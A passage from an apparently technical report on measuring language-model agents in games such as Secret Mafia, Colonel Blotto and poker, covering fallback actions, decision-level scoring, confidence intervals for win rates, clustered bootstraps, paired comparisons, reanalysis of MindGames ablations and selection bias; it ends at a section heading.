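When a retry fails, the simulator needs a fallback action, and the choice of action can favour one side. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, replacing an unreadable answer with "cooperate" gives 5 points to any opponent that defects. Unreadable answers then still distort the scores, even though the error table shows zero errors. A random legal move is usually more neutral, but it would still help the Mafia, who gain when villagers vote at random. The simulator should log each use of the fallback.

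A repaired game also differs from a competition with strict rules. If the competition eliminates an agent after two invalid votes, the developer needs to test under that rule to learn how often the agent forfeits. Matches under the repaired rules can then measure how well it plays when nobody forfeits.

Organisers can make repairs too, if they announce them and apply them to everyone. Before confirming the Orak results, AIcrowd put the Pokémon scores on a consistent scale from 0 to 1 and fixed a fault that had stopped milestone counters from resetting between episodes. It described both changes in its announcement and applied them to all final standings.

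### Scoring decisions instead of outcomes

If the outcome of a match depends mostly on other players, a developer can score the agent's decisions directly. In a social deduction game, the simulator stores every player's true role, so the developer can check the agent's guesses about the others without waiting to see who wins.

*Revac* (Arya, Anish and Ranjan, 2026) describes such a test for Revac_8, the agent that won the Unlimited division in Secret Mafia. The test consists of 13 difficult situations, with conflicting role claims, deceptive statements or nights when nobody died. Half of the score is the share of players whose roles the agent identifies correctly, and the other half is a language-model judge's rating of its reasoning. In the competition's six-player setup, a Villager that knew its own role and guessed the rest at random would average 40% on role identification.

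Every version faces the same 13 situations, which removes the luck of the role draw and the opponents, but 13 is a very small sample.

| Model | Revac2.1 (with memory) | Revac_8 (with memory and choice of tone) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The final version scored higher with one of the three models and slightly lower with the other two. If the standard deviation of scores across situations is 0.2, each average has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, so the two declines are weak evidence that the final version is worse. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not statistically robust.

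The decision test, which covers role guesses and written reasoning, also misses much of what changed between the versions. Revac_8 added a component that chooses a tone of voice, such as aggressive or withdrawn, to persuade other players, and the test cannot show whether anyone is persuaded. In the competition, Revac_8 won 83% of 52 matches and Revac2.1 won 62% of 85. Noise alone would rarely produce a gap that large at those sample sizes, so the noisy game gave clearer evidence here than the decision test did, although the two agents may have met different opponents.

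*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) scores agents' beliefs during live matches of seven-player Mafia. After each public message, the system copies every living agent's conversation and asks the copy whom it suspects. The answers never enter the conversation the agent uses to play. In a batch of 30 matches, agents identified 1.5% of the living Mafia players in the first round and 62.5% in the second. Their latest top suspect matched 176 of 204 votes (86%), compared with about 24% for random choices. When agents gave a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, their average confidence was 90% and their accuracy was 61%.

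Such records help a developer see whether an agent lost because it suspected the wrong player or because it voted against its own suspicion. The 204 observations from 30 matches are not independent, since the voters in a match all react to the same conversation. The answers are also noisy. When Karpov and colleagues repeated questions at nine saved positions, 42 of 90 pairs of answers disagreed.

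They also compared 120 matches with questions and 120 without, to check whether the questions affected play. The Mafia won 84 of the matches with questions and 89 of those without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +7 percentage points, so the comparison detected no effect but could easily have missed one of ten points. The stronger reason to trust the method is that it keeps the questions out of the agents' conversations.

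Two-player games with a computable solution allow a stricter test. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three language models of 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker. For each game, a solver computed a near-equilibrium strategy, which an opponent can hardly exploit. At each decision, the researchers asked the model for its action and then, in a separate request, for the probabilities of what the opponent might be hiding. They compared those probabilities with the correct ones for an equilibrium opponent, and compared the action with the best response to the probabilities the model gave.

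The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the model gives 50% to each of two hidden cards and the correct probabilities are 80% and 20%, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. On average, the models' stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 from the correct probabilities. The models gave 39% to 53% probability to actions that were best responses to their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. A win rate would not show this weak link between belief and action, because poor decisions sometimes win. But the two requests describe the opponent differently, so the mismatch does not prove that a model ignored a belief it held.

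This method could work for Colonel Blotto, where all 20 troops can be divided among three battlefields in only 231 ways, few enough for a solver to handle easily. It cannot work for the discussion in Secret Mafia, where any text is a legal move and nobody can compute the best one.

Kingston and colleagues' software also withholds a belief score that the test cannot support, either because the score rests on fewer than 30 usable decisions or because the model gives the same action and belief whatever it sees. The software keeps the withheld score in its records with the reason, such as the game offering too few distinct situations. A developer who leaves Secret Mafia out of an average can likewise publish the number of matches, the results, the error counts and the reason for the exclusion.

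## Computing the confidence interval for a win rate

The rough margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed win rate works well for a few hundred independent matches with a win rate near 50%. It is unreliable for short tests or lopsided results, and it can be far too narrow when results depend on one another.

### Four methods for wins and losses

Statisticians call the range with this rough margin the Wald interval. For k wins in n matches, with an observed win rate p̂ = k/n, it is

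Wald: p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The formula calculates the standard error from the observed win rate, which may be far from the true rate. An agent that wins every match therefore gets an interval of zero width, and one that wins nearly every match gets an interval that extends past 100%. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on arcade-style games described in text. Gemini 3 Flash won 24 of 25 attempts at one game, Escape, which gives a Wald interval from 88% to 104%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this happens whenever the observed rate is within 3.84/(n + 3.84) of 0 or 1. For 25 matches, that means below 13% or above 87%.

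The Wald interval also covers the true value less often than it should. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, describe its coverage as chaotic and warn against the usual textbook rules for when it is safe. Suppose an agent's true win rate is 90%. With 29 matches per experiment, the Wald interval contains that rate in about 95% of experiments, but with 30 matches it does so in only 81%. The drop occurs because winning 29 of 30 matches, which happens 14% of the time, gives an interval that starts at 90.2%, just above the true rate. The interval for 28 wins in 29 matches starts at 89.9% and so includes the true rate.

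Averaging over many true rates smooths out these jumps, but the interval still contains the true rate less often than it should. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval starts from the true win rate instead. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p:

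|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96,

Wilson: ( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

CerebrAI's Secret Mafia agent won 41 of its 50 matches. With z²/n = 3.84/50 = 0.077, the centre is (0.82 + 0.038)/1.077 = 0.797 and the margin is 0.105, so the interval runs from 69% to 90%. The centre is closer to 50% than the observed 82% is, because it is the win rate the agent would have with about two more wins and two more losses.

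Wilson's method is still approximate and can be inaccurate for an agent that almost never wins. With 50 matches and a true win rate of 0.35%, the interval covers the true rate only 84% of the time, because a single win moves its lower end above 0.35%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its lower end is the true win rate at which k or more wins would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer wins would occur 2.5% of the time. Software computes the lower end as the 2.5% point of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, or 0 if there are no wins, and the upper end as the 97.5% point of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, or 1 if there are no losses. Whatever the true rate is, the interval covers it at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

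A Beta-posterior interval is a credible interval. If the prior treats every win rate as equally plausible, the posterior after k wins in n matches is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

| Method | 41 wins in 50 | 0 wins in 25 | Coverage after 30 matches at a true win rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 71% to 93% | 0% to 0% | 81% |
| Wilson | 69% to 90% | 0% to 13% | 97% |
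| Clopper-Pearson | 69% to 91% | 0% to 14% | 99% |
| Beta posterior | 69% to 90% | 0.1% to 13% | 97% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta-posterior interval. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Beta posterior whose prior adds half a win and half a loss instead of one of each. For larger samples, they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds 1.92 wins and 1.92 losses to the record and then applies the Wald formula. It is simple, but in a follow-up paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), they found it was on average the widest of the five intervals they compared.

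The Wilson interval is a sensible default for most win rates. SciPy, a standard Python library, includes both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals. The offline test MG-Ref reports Wilson intervals, although its schedule lists Wald margins. Wilson and Wald margins differ little near a 50% win rate, where 30 matches give a margin of 17 percentage points with Wilson and 18 with Wald.

### An agent that never wins

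Each of the nine models in the arcade-game test lost all 25 of its attempts at Boulder Dash. Li, Lin and colleagues report this as a win rate of 0% with a Wilson interval from 0% to 13%. With no wins in n attempts, the upper end of the interval simplifies to 3.84/(n + 3.84). An agent with a true win rate of 13% would lose 25 independent attempts in a row about 3% of the time, so a 0–25 record does not show that the agent can't win. The upper end would fall to 5% after 73 straight losses.

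After 25 straight losses, an ordinary bootstrap fails as badly as the Wald interval, because it resamples the recorded matches and every sample contains only losses. The Beta-posterior interval has a smaller flaw. It never includes zero, because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. After a run of losses, a developer can instead leave out the whole 5% at the upper end, which gives a range from 0% to 11%.

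The 25 attempts were five runs on each of five levels. If runs on the same level always ended the same way, there would be only five independent results, and the upper end of the interval would be 43%. Because every run was a loss, the similarity between runs on the same level can't be estimated from the data, so the upper end could be anywhere from 13% to 43%.

### Draws, scores and chips

The coin-flip formulas need exactly two outcomes. In chess, Plomecka and colleagues score a draw as half a win. If a share d of the matches are draws and the average score is m, the variance of one match is

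m(1 − m) − d/4

Suppose an agent wins 30 of 100 games, draws 50 and loses 20. Counting each draw as half a win, its average score is 55%, and the per-game variance is 0.2475 − 0.125 = 0.1225. The 95% margin is 6.9 points, while the coin-flip formula would give 9.8. A developer can also count only wins, which gives 30% and a valid Wilson interval, or drop the draws, which gives 60% (30 wins in 50 decisive games). These rates measure different things, so a report should state how its win rate treats draws.

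The rules may also let several agents win the same match. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, *MINDGAMES* counts every player with the highest total as a winner. Three agents that always defect would tie and all win, so the usual baseline win rate of one-third applies only if ties are rare.

For scores in general, the developer can compute the standard deviation s of the match scores and use

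mean ± t × s/√n

The multiplier t replaces 1.96 because the standard deviation s is uncertain in a small sample. It is 2.36 for eight matches and approaches 1.96 as the number of matches grows. Suppose eight poker sessions end with +120, −40, +60, −180, +200, +20, −60 and +80 big blinds. The mean is +25 and the standard deviation is 118, so the margin is 2.36 × 118/√8 ≈ 99. The 95% interval runs from −74 to +124, so the developer can't tell whether the agent is winning or losing money.

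Even this interval may be too narrow when results are measured in chips. If an agent loses its whole stack once in every thousand hands, a short record may contain no such hand, and the standard deviation computed from it will be too small. Plomecka and colleagues avoid this problem in their combined ratings by reducing each 100-hand poker match to a win, draw or loss. This limits the influence of one huge pot but treats a win by one chip the same as a win by thousands.

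Rescaled scores need fixed limits. The arcade-game test sets the lowest reward any agent obtained on a level to 0 and the highest to 1, so when a new agent sets a record high, the scores of all earlier agents fall even though they haven't played again. Using the lowest and highest rewards the rules allow, where these exist, avoids this.

### Results that depend on each other

The MindGames data contain one row per player per match. If the same agent holds both seats on a Codenames team, each match produces two rows with the same result. Fifty such matches give 100 rows, and treating them as 100 independent results produces a margin of error of 10 percentage points instead of the correct 14. If the agent holds one seat on each team, every match gives it one win and one loss, so its win rate is 50% however well it plays. Rows from the same match share an identifier, so the developer can average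 each agent's rows within a match and count the match once.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *When Agents Slow Down*, where they rated coding agents after different amounts of computation. They recorded the best solution each session had found so far, so a later checkpoint could never lose to an earlier one from the same session. They excluded these comparisons from the ratings that track how one system improves, because the outcomes were fixed in advance.

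Most dependence is weaker than this, such as the dependence between hands in one poker session, matches on the same seed, or the two halves of a mirrored pair.

The effect on the variance follows from the correlation ρ between two results in the same group. In a group of m results, each with variance σ², the variance of the sum includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

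σ²/m × ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

The first factor, σ²/m, is the variance for independent results. The second is the design effect, which *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The margin of error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, and n linked results give as much information as n divided by the design effect independent results.

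For example, a developer might measure a Colonel Blotto agent by the share of rounds it wins. Thirty matches of nine rounds give 270 results, and the margin of error is 6 points if the rounds are independent. If rounds in the same match have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6. The margin then rises to about 10 points, and the 270 rounds give about as much information as 104 independent rounds.

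To estimate ρ from groups of equal size, the developer computes A, which is m times the variance of the group averages, and B, the average variance within groups. Then

ρ = (A − B) / (A + (m − 1)B)

Qiu tested the design effect on mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when its 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool only 51% of the time. Qiu estimated ρ as 0.74 from a separate pilot, which gives a design effect of about 7.7, and widened the intervals by a factor of 2.8, the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, coverage rose to between 93% and 98%. A developer who replays a few seeds many times could also estimate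 ρ from a pilot on other seeds and widen the intervals to match.

### The clustered bootstrap

The clustered bootstrap accounts for dependence without a separate estimate of ρ. It resamples whole groups instead of single results:

1. Choose groups that are independent of each other, such as matches, poker sessions or mirrored seed pairs.
2. From the G recorded groups, draw G at random with replacement. Some groups will appear more than once and others not at all.
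3. Keep all the results of each drawn group together and compute the win rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the win rates and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points as the ends of the interval.

Suppose an agent plays 20 mirrored pairs in a game where moving first is a large advantage. It wins both matches in 4 pairs, splits 14 and loses both in 2, for 22 wins in 40 matches, or 55%. Treating the matches as independent gives a margin of 15 points. Scoring each pair as 1, ½ or 0 instead gives a variance of 0.0725, so the average pair score has a standard error of √(0.0725/20), or 6.0 points, and a margin of 12 points. A bootstrap over pairs gives about the same interval, roughly 43% to 67%.

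The interval is narrower here because ρ is negative (about −0.4). An agent that wins one half of a pair by moving first tends to lose the other half. Plomecka and colleagues also got narrower intervals by treating mirrored matches as units, and the design-effect formula implies correlations of about −0.2 for their data.

The bootstrap should also preserve whatever the design fixes. Plomecka and colleagues draw their 500 resamples separately within each pair of models, so every pair keeps its number of matches. A developer who uses role quotas should resample within each role. Otherwise, the number of Mafia matches will vary between resamples, and the interval will include noise that the quotas removed.

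Qiu gives an example of this mistake. When the mix of topics and difficulty levels in a mathematics test changed from draw to draw, the design-effect formula predicted the extra variation fairly well, as if the problems came in linked groups. When the mix was fixed, the extra variation disappeared and ordinary intervals covered the target 99% of the time. Similarly, a large ρ between matches with the same role can mean only that roles were drawn at random.

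### When there are too few groups

A clustered bootstrap needs many groups because it estimates how much groups differ using only the groups in the data. In Qiu's mathematics test, the bootstrap's 95% intervals had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. In a test of coding tasks from different software repositories, coverage was 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, since every resample of a single group is identical.

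A bootstrap over five groups gives a standard error about 11% too small, even when the groups are independent and the scores are well behaved. Liu and colleagues resample whole sessions and have five for each agent and task, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

Bowyer and colleagues tested a formula for clustered standard errors, which also failed in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with groups had the right coverage at every sample size. It gives each group its own win rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. To use it, the developer draws thousands of combinations of an overall rate and an amount of spread among the group rates, weights each combination by how probable it makes the recorded results, and reads the interval from the weighted overall rates. The comparison favored this method because the simulated data came from the same model.

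When an agent learns between matches, each result depends on the matches before it. *MINDGAMES* reports that team Phoebus's Secret Mafia agent improved from 60% to 80% over 20 consecutive matches. If these figures compare the first ten matches with the last ten, an agent with a constant 70% win rate would show at least as large an improvement about 23% of the time. If learning does affect the win rate, the developer can restart the agent many times with an empty memory and treat each run as one group when computing the interval.

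Whether opponents count as groups depends on the claim. If a developer plays all three MG-Ref opponents in Colonel Blotto equally often and reports the win rate against those three, the differences between them add no noise. If the developer wants the win rate against Colonel Blotto agents in general, three opponents are too small a sample for a bootstrap over them to give a reliable interval.

In Qiu's coding test, an intermediate case, drawing five tasks from each of 8 of the 10 eligible repositories gave a standard deviation 4% smaller than drawing the same number of tasks at random. The sample contained most of the pool, so little variation between repositories remained.

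### Weighting the roles

A role-weighted win rate is the sum of the win rates in each role, each multiplied by a weight chosen before the matches. Its standard error is √( sum of w² × p̂(1 − p̂)/n ), the formula given earlier for role quotas, where w, p̂ and n are each role's weight, win rate and number of matches.

Suppose a Secret Mafia agent wins all 10 of its matches as Mafia and 8 of 20 on the village side. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, its win rate is 60%, with a standard error of 7.3 points and a 95% interval from 46% to 74%. But the formula assigns no uncertainty to the 10–0 record. The developer can instead draw a Mafia win rate from Beta(11, 1) and a village win rate from Beta(9, 13), combine them with the same weights, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results runs from roughly 44% to 72%.

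RLGaming's results show how much the choice of weights matters. Judging by the role-conditioned win rates discussed earlier, the team's overall win rates of 52% and 78% appear to weight the two sides equally. The table applies different weights to the same results and assumes that every village role has the same win rate.

| Weight on Mafia matches | Early agent | Final agent | Improvement (points) |
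|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, both sides equal | 52% | 78% | 26 |
| 1/3, the share of seats | 40% | 72% | 32 |
| 1/4, all four roles equal | 34% | 69% | 35 |

*MINDGAMES* uses the weight of 1/4, because it takes a plain average over an agent's roles when it compares the agent's results across them. The weight of 1/3 is right for predicting how often the agent will win when the game assigns roles at random.

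Fixed weights also correct for the missing records of players who died before acting. These players were probably almost all on the village side. If so, the loss of 11% of rows in the MindGames final stage raises the share of Mafia rows from 33% to about 37%. Under random voting, this would raise an agent's apparent win rate from 38% to 41%. A developer can also recover the missing results, because each surviving player's row lists the agents in the other seats and the final reward for every seat.

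### Checking a published interval

Team GB's win rate of 78.4% in Colonel Blotto has a narrow confidence interval, 77.36% to 79.44%. For 784 wins in 1,000 independent matches, the Wilson formula gives a wider interval, 75.7% to 80.8%. *MINDGAMES* does not say how the team computed its interval, so a reader should look for the team's own explanation before calling it a mistake.

Neither draws nor mirrored pairs can explain a margin as small as the reported 1.04 points. Draws reduce the variance, but even if the 78.4% is an average score and the agent drew as often as that score allows, the margin would be 1.5 points. With mirrored pairs, the margin would be at least 2.2 points, even if the agent never lost both halves of a pair.

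There are other possible explanations. The team may have played a fixed number of matches against each of several opponents, beating some almost every time and losing to others almost every time. The results against each opponent would then vary little, and the narrow interval would be correct for that set of opponents. Alternatively, the team may have counted rounds instead of matches. Colonel Blotto matches in the final stage averaged 6.9 turns, and 6,900 independent rounds would give a margin of 0.97 points. However, rounds within a match are unlikely to be independent.

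The closest match comes from assuming that 1,000 is the number of matches in each of several runs. Six such runs would give a margin of exactly 1.04 points. That fit may be a coincidence. The team could settle the question by publishing the number of runs, the opponents and the unit it counted.

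## Comparing two agents or two versions of one agent

To find out whether one agent is better than another, a developer needs a confidence interval for the difference between their win rates. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap can give the wrong answer.

Suppose an old version wins 50 of 100 matches and a new version wins 64 of another 100. The 95% Wilson intervals for their win rates, 40% to 60% and 54% to 73%, overlap. But the 95% interval for the 14-point difference runs from 0.4 to 27.6 points and excludes zero.

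### The interval for independent matches

If the new version wins a share p₁ of n₁ matches and the old version wins a share p₂ of n₂ separate matches, the interval for the difference is

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the difference between two agents' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that a reader can compute it from published standard errors even if the two agents played different matches.

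If both win rates have the same standard error, their separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the win rates are more than 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. By the formula, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, so the interval for the difference excludes zero once the win rates are more than 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 of the original standard errors apart. When the win rates differ by between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors, the separate intervals overlap even though the difference is statistically significant.

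Readers also make the opposite mistake of treating two agents as different because one win rate lies outside the other's interval. That takes a gap of only 1.96 standard errors, which two equal agents would show about 17% of the time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example from a report on the Llama 3 models. Scores on a test of 164 programming problems had margins of about 7 points, so two models had to differ by about 10 points to be told apart, and many did not.

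In the example that opened this report, the new prompt won 18 of 30 matches and the old one won 15. The difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval from −15 to +35, so the new prompt could be much better or somewhat worse.

An interval that includes zero also does not show that two versions are equally good. To support a claim of equality, the developer has to choose the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points. Even if both versions win exactly 50% of their matches, this takes about 770 matches per version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind, with the limits fixed in advance.

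In short tests, the simple formula gives intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that they contained the true difference far less often than they should. An alternative is Newcombe's method, which builds the interval from the Wilson interval of each version. If those run from l₁ to u₁ for the new version and from l₂ to u₂ for the old one, the ends are

lower: p₁ − p₂ − √( (p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)² )

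upper: p₁ − p₂ + √( (u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)² )

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. The developer draws a few thousand win rates for each version from its Beta posterior, pairs them, and subtracts the old version's rate from the new version's. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% interval for the difference in win rate, and the share above zero is the probability that the new version is better. If the new version won 18 of 30 games and the old version won 15 of 30, that probability is about 78%, assuming every win rate was equally plausible beforehand.

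### Paired results from shared seeds

If both versions play the same list of seeds, with the same role and seat on each, the developer can compare them seed by seed. Suppose they play 100 seeds with these results:

| | Old version won | Old version lost |
|---|---|---|
| New version won | 40 | 20 |
| New version lost | 8 | 32 |

The new version won 60 matches and the old one won 48. The difference is 12 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to +26 if the results are treated as independent. But 72 of the 100 seeds gave the same result with both versions, so only the other 28 help show which version is better. The new version won 20 of those.

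McNemar's test uses only those 28 seeds. If the versions were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to win any one of these seeds, so the split would be distributed like 28 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as lopsided as 20–8, in either direction, would then have a probability of 3.6%. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a general one, uses this exact binomial version of the test.

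With many such seeds, an approximation is accurate enough. If the new version alone wins b seeds and the old version alone wins c, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The statistic here is 11²/28 ≈ 4.3, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this form, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, switches from the exact test to this form at 25 informative pairs.

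McNemar's test does not measure the size of the improvement. A 20–8 split would be just as significant among 1,000 seeds, but the difference would be only 1.2 points. The developer therefore also needs the interval for the paired difference over n seeds:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

For the example, this gives 12 ± 10 points, or +2 to +22.

A bootstrap over pairs gives about the same interval and also works for scores or drawn games. For each resample of 100 seeds, the developer records the difference between the two versions' win rates. Both versions must use the same resampled seeds, as in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), because resampling separately for each version would break up the pairs and widen the interval again. With only a few dozen seeds, the paired formula and the bootstrap also give intervals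 that are too narrow, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the pairs.

Pairing helps because the two versions tend to win and lose on the same seeds. Their results in the table have a correlation of 0.46. This is close to the correlation of 0.48 that two copies of RLGaming's early Secret Mafia agent would have if they shared only the role draw. Wang found that pairing roughly halves the variance of the difference on many question benchmarks, which also implies a correlation of about 0.5.

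Pairing cannot remove the noise from randomly sampling the models' text. Wang found that this noise was usually larger than the remaining noise from the choice of questions, and recommends averaging several answers to each question. In a game, the developer can instead play games on more seeds. Giving both versions the same seed for sampling text would not help, because the new prompt changes the probabilities from which the model draws.

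A developer can check the whole procedure by running the old version twice through the seed list and comparing the two runs as if they were different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such a test. The interval for the difference should exclude zero only about one time in twenty, so a large difference suggests a fault, such as a provider's update between the runs.

### Reanalysing the MindGames ablations

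Several MindGames teams reported ablations, tests that add or remove parts of an agent to see how its win rate changes. *MINDGAMES* gives most of these win rates without match counts or intervals, but likely match counts can be inferred from the percentages. For example, RLGaming's small-model agent for Secret Mafia had win rates of 21.7%, 25.0%, 16.7% and 45.0%, and 60 is the smallest number of matches that fits all four.

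The table gives Newcombe intervals for differences between independent win rates. The last column, z, is the difference divided by its standard error. A difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *MINDGAMES* reports the match counts for CerebrAI, and the other counts are inferred.

| Change | Wins before and after | Difference and 95% interval (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
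| RLGaming, small model: revised prompt | 13/60, 15/60 | +3 (−12 to +18) | 0.4 |
| RLGaming, small model: memory added | 15/60, 10/60 | −8 (−23 to +6) | −1.1 |
| RLGaming, small model: fine-tuning added | 10/60, 27/60 | +28 (+12 to +43) | 3.5 |
| RLGaming, GPT-5 nano: three additions together | 26/50, 39/50 | +26 (+7 to +42) | 2.8 |
| Phoebus: minimal prompt to two-part agent | 3/20, 14/20 | +55 (+25 to +73) | 4.2 |
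| Phoebus: start and end of a 20-match run | 6/10, 8/10 | +20 (−19 to +52) | 1.0 |
| CerebrAI: version 14u to version 25 | 33/50, 41/50 | +16 (−1 to +32) | 1.9 |

RLGaming's memory layer summarised what the other players had said and guessed their roles. The team concluded that adding it without fine-tuning hurt the agent. But if the layer had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time. The percentages would also fit 120 matches per version, but z would then rise only to 1.6. The interval does suggest that the layer did not raise the win rate by much more than 6 points.

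The gain from fine-tuning is much too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 28-point estimate may be too high, because the 16.7% baseline may have been low by chance. Measured from the 25.0% recorded before the team added memory, the gain is 20 points, with an interval from 3 to 36.

RLGaming says that fine-tuning taught the model to use its memory. To test that explanation, the team would also need a fine-tuned agent without memory, which the reported ablation does not include. The result comes from one fine-tuned model, and another training run might turn out differently. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) compared models from repeated training runs of the same method and found that the differences between them could be statistically significant. A significant difference between two trained models is therefore not enough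 to show that their training methods differ in performance.

In RLGaming's ablation with GPT-5 nano, the win rate rose from 52% to 62%, then 70%, then 78% as the team added, in turn, a structured view of the game, explicit reasoning about beliefs and goals, and lessons from self-play. The total gain is significant, but each step is only about one standard error. The results therefore support the three additions together but don't show how much each contributed.

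### What a second team's result adds

Team Tungsten also found that memory hurt its agent. *MINDGAMES* treats the agreement between the two reports as evidence that memory and similar additions often make models perform worse if they have not been trained to use them.

The agreement between the two teams adds only a little evidence, because both would see a decline about a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference. *MINDGAMES* does not report how large Tungsten's decline was. The team rated its agents from 434 matches, shuffled into 100 different orders. Shuffling reduces the effect of match order on the ratings but does not add matches. Both teams also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, so their agreement is weak evidence about other models.

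The agent that won the Unlimited division used memory without any fine-tuning. Arya and colleagues report that adding memory to an early version raised its score on their 13 test situations from 0.63 to 0.74 with GPT-5 and from 0.59 to 0.68 with Kimi K2. With GPT-5 mini, the score stayed at 0.66. Thirteen situations are weak evidence too, and there are no win rates for this step, but the results are compatible with memory helping larger models and hurting smaller ones.

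A study outside these games gives RLGaming's explanation some support. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 memory methods with three models, including Qwen3-8B, and kept the rest of the agent the same. Retrieving more stored entries helped agents answer questions about long conversations but hurt their decisions in multi-step tasks. In one model, attention shifted from the current task to the retrieved text as that text grew longer. The best method varied by task, so the study does not support a general rule that memory hurts. Detecting a drop from 25% to 16.7% with 80% power would still take about 370 matches per version.

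### Large improvements with uncertain sizes

Phoebus's improvement from 15% to 70% is almost certainly real. *MINDGAMES* describes it as 4.7-fold, but that ratio depends heavily on the minimal version's three wins. With two wins it would have been 7, and with four, 3.5. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.6 to 14.

*MINDGAMES* also reports a 9-fold improvement for the village and a 2.5-fold improvement for the Mafia, and concludes that better architectures help the village roles more. The 9-fold figure is relative to a baseline of one win in 12 matches. In percentage points, the village gained 67 and the Mafia gained 38, and the difference between these gains has a z-score of only about 1.1. RLGaming's results with GPT-5 nano also show a larger gain for the village, but the Mafia win rate started at about 88%, so it could rise by at most 12 points.

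The rise from 60% to 80%, which Phoebus attributed to learning, could easily be luck. It fits 6 wins in 10 matches followed by 8 in 10, or 14 wins in 20 overall, so these may be the same 20 matches that gave the 70%.

### Choosing the best of many versions

CerebrAI tried about 25 versions of its Secret Mafia agent. When a developer picks the best of that many versions by win rate, the winning version's measured rate will usually be higher than its true rate, because it probably won partly through luck.

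Suppose 25 versions each play 50 matches and all have a true win rate of 50%. Each observed win rate has a standard error of 7.1 points. The highest of 25 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.97 standard errors above the centre, so the best version is expected to score

50% + 1.97 × 7.1 points ≈ 64%

An agent with a true win rate of 50% would win 32 or more of 50 matches only about 3% of the time. Among 25 such agents, at least one would do so 56% of the time. The best score averages about 58% among 5 such agents and 68% among 100.

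Choosing the highest-scoring version can still yield a better agent. Suppose the versions' true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest scorer among 25 would then score about 67% on average, but its true win rate would average about 56%. The developer would report a gain of 17 points when the real gain was almost 6.

The simplest remedy is to play new matches with the chosen version and the old one, and to report only those. With 200 new matches each, the difference in win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points and no selection bias. Adding the original 50 matches would bring back some of the bias, inflating the chosen version's win rate by almost 3 points in the example with 25 equal versions.

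The frozen final stage of MindGames provided fresh matches of this kind. CerebrAI's 82% for version 25 came from the final, so choosing among 25 versions earlier did not inflate it. But if a team enters several versions in a final and quotes only the best result, selection can inflate that result too. For example, In2AI had seven of the top ten Colonel Blotto agents in the Unlimited division, and the one with the highest win rate (96.8%) had played the fewest matches of the seven (31).

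### Correcting for multiple comparisons

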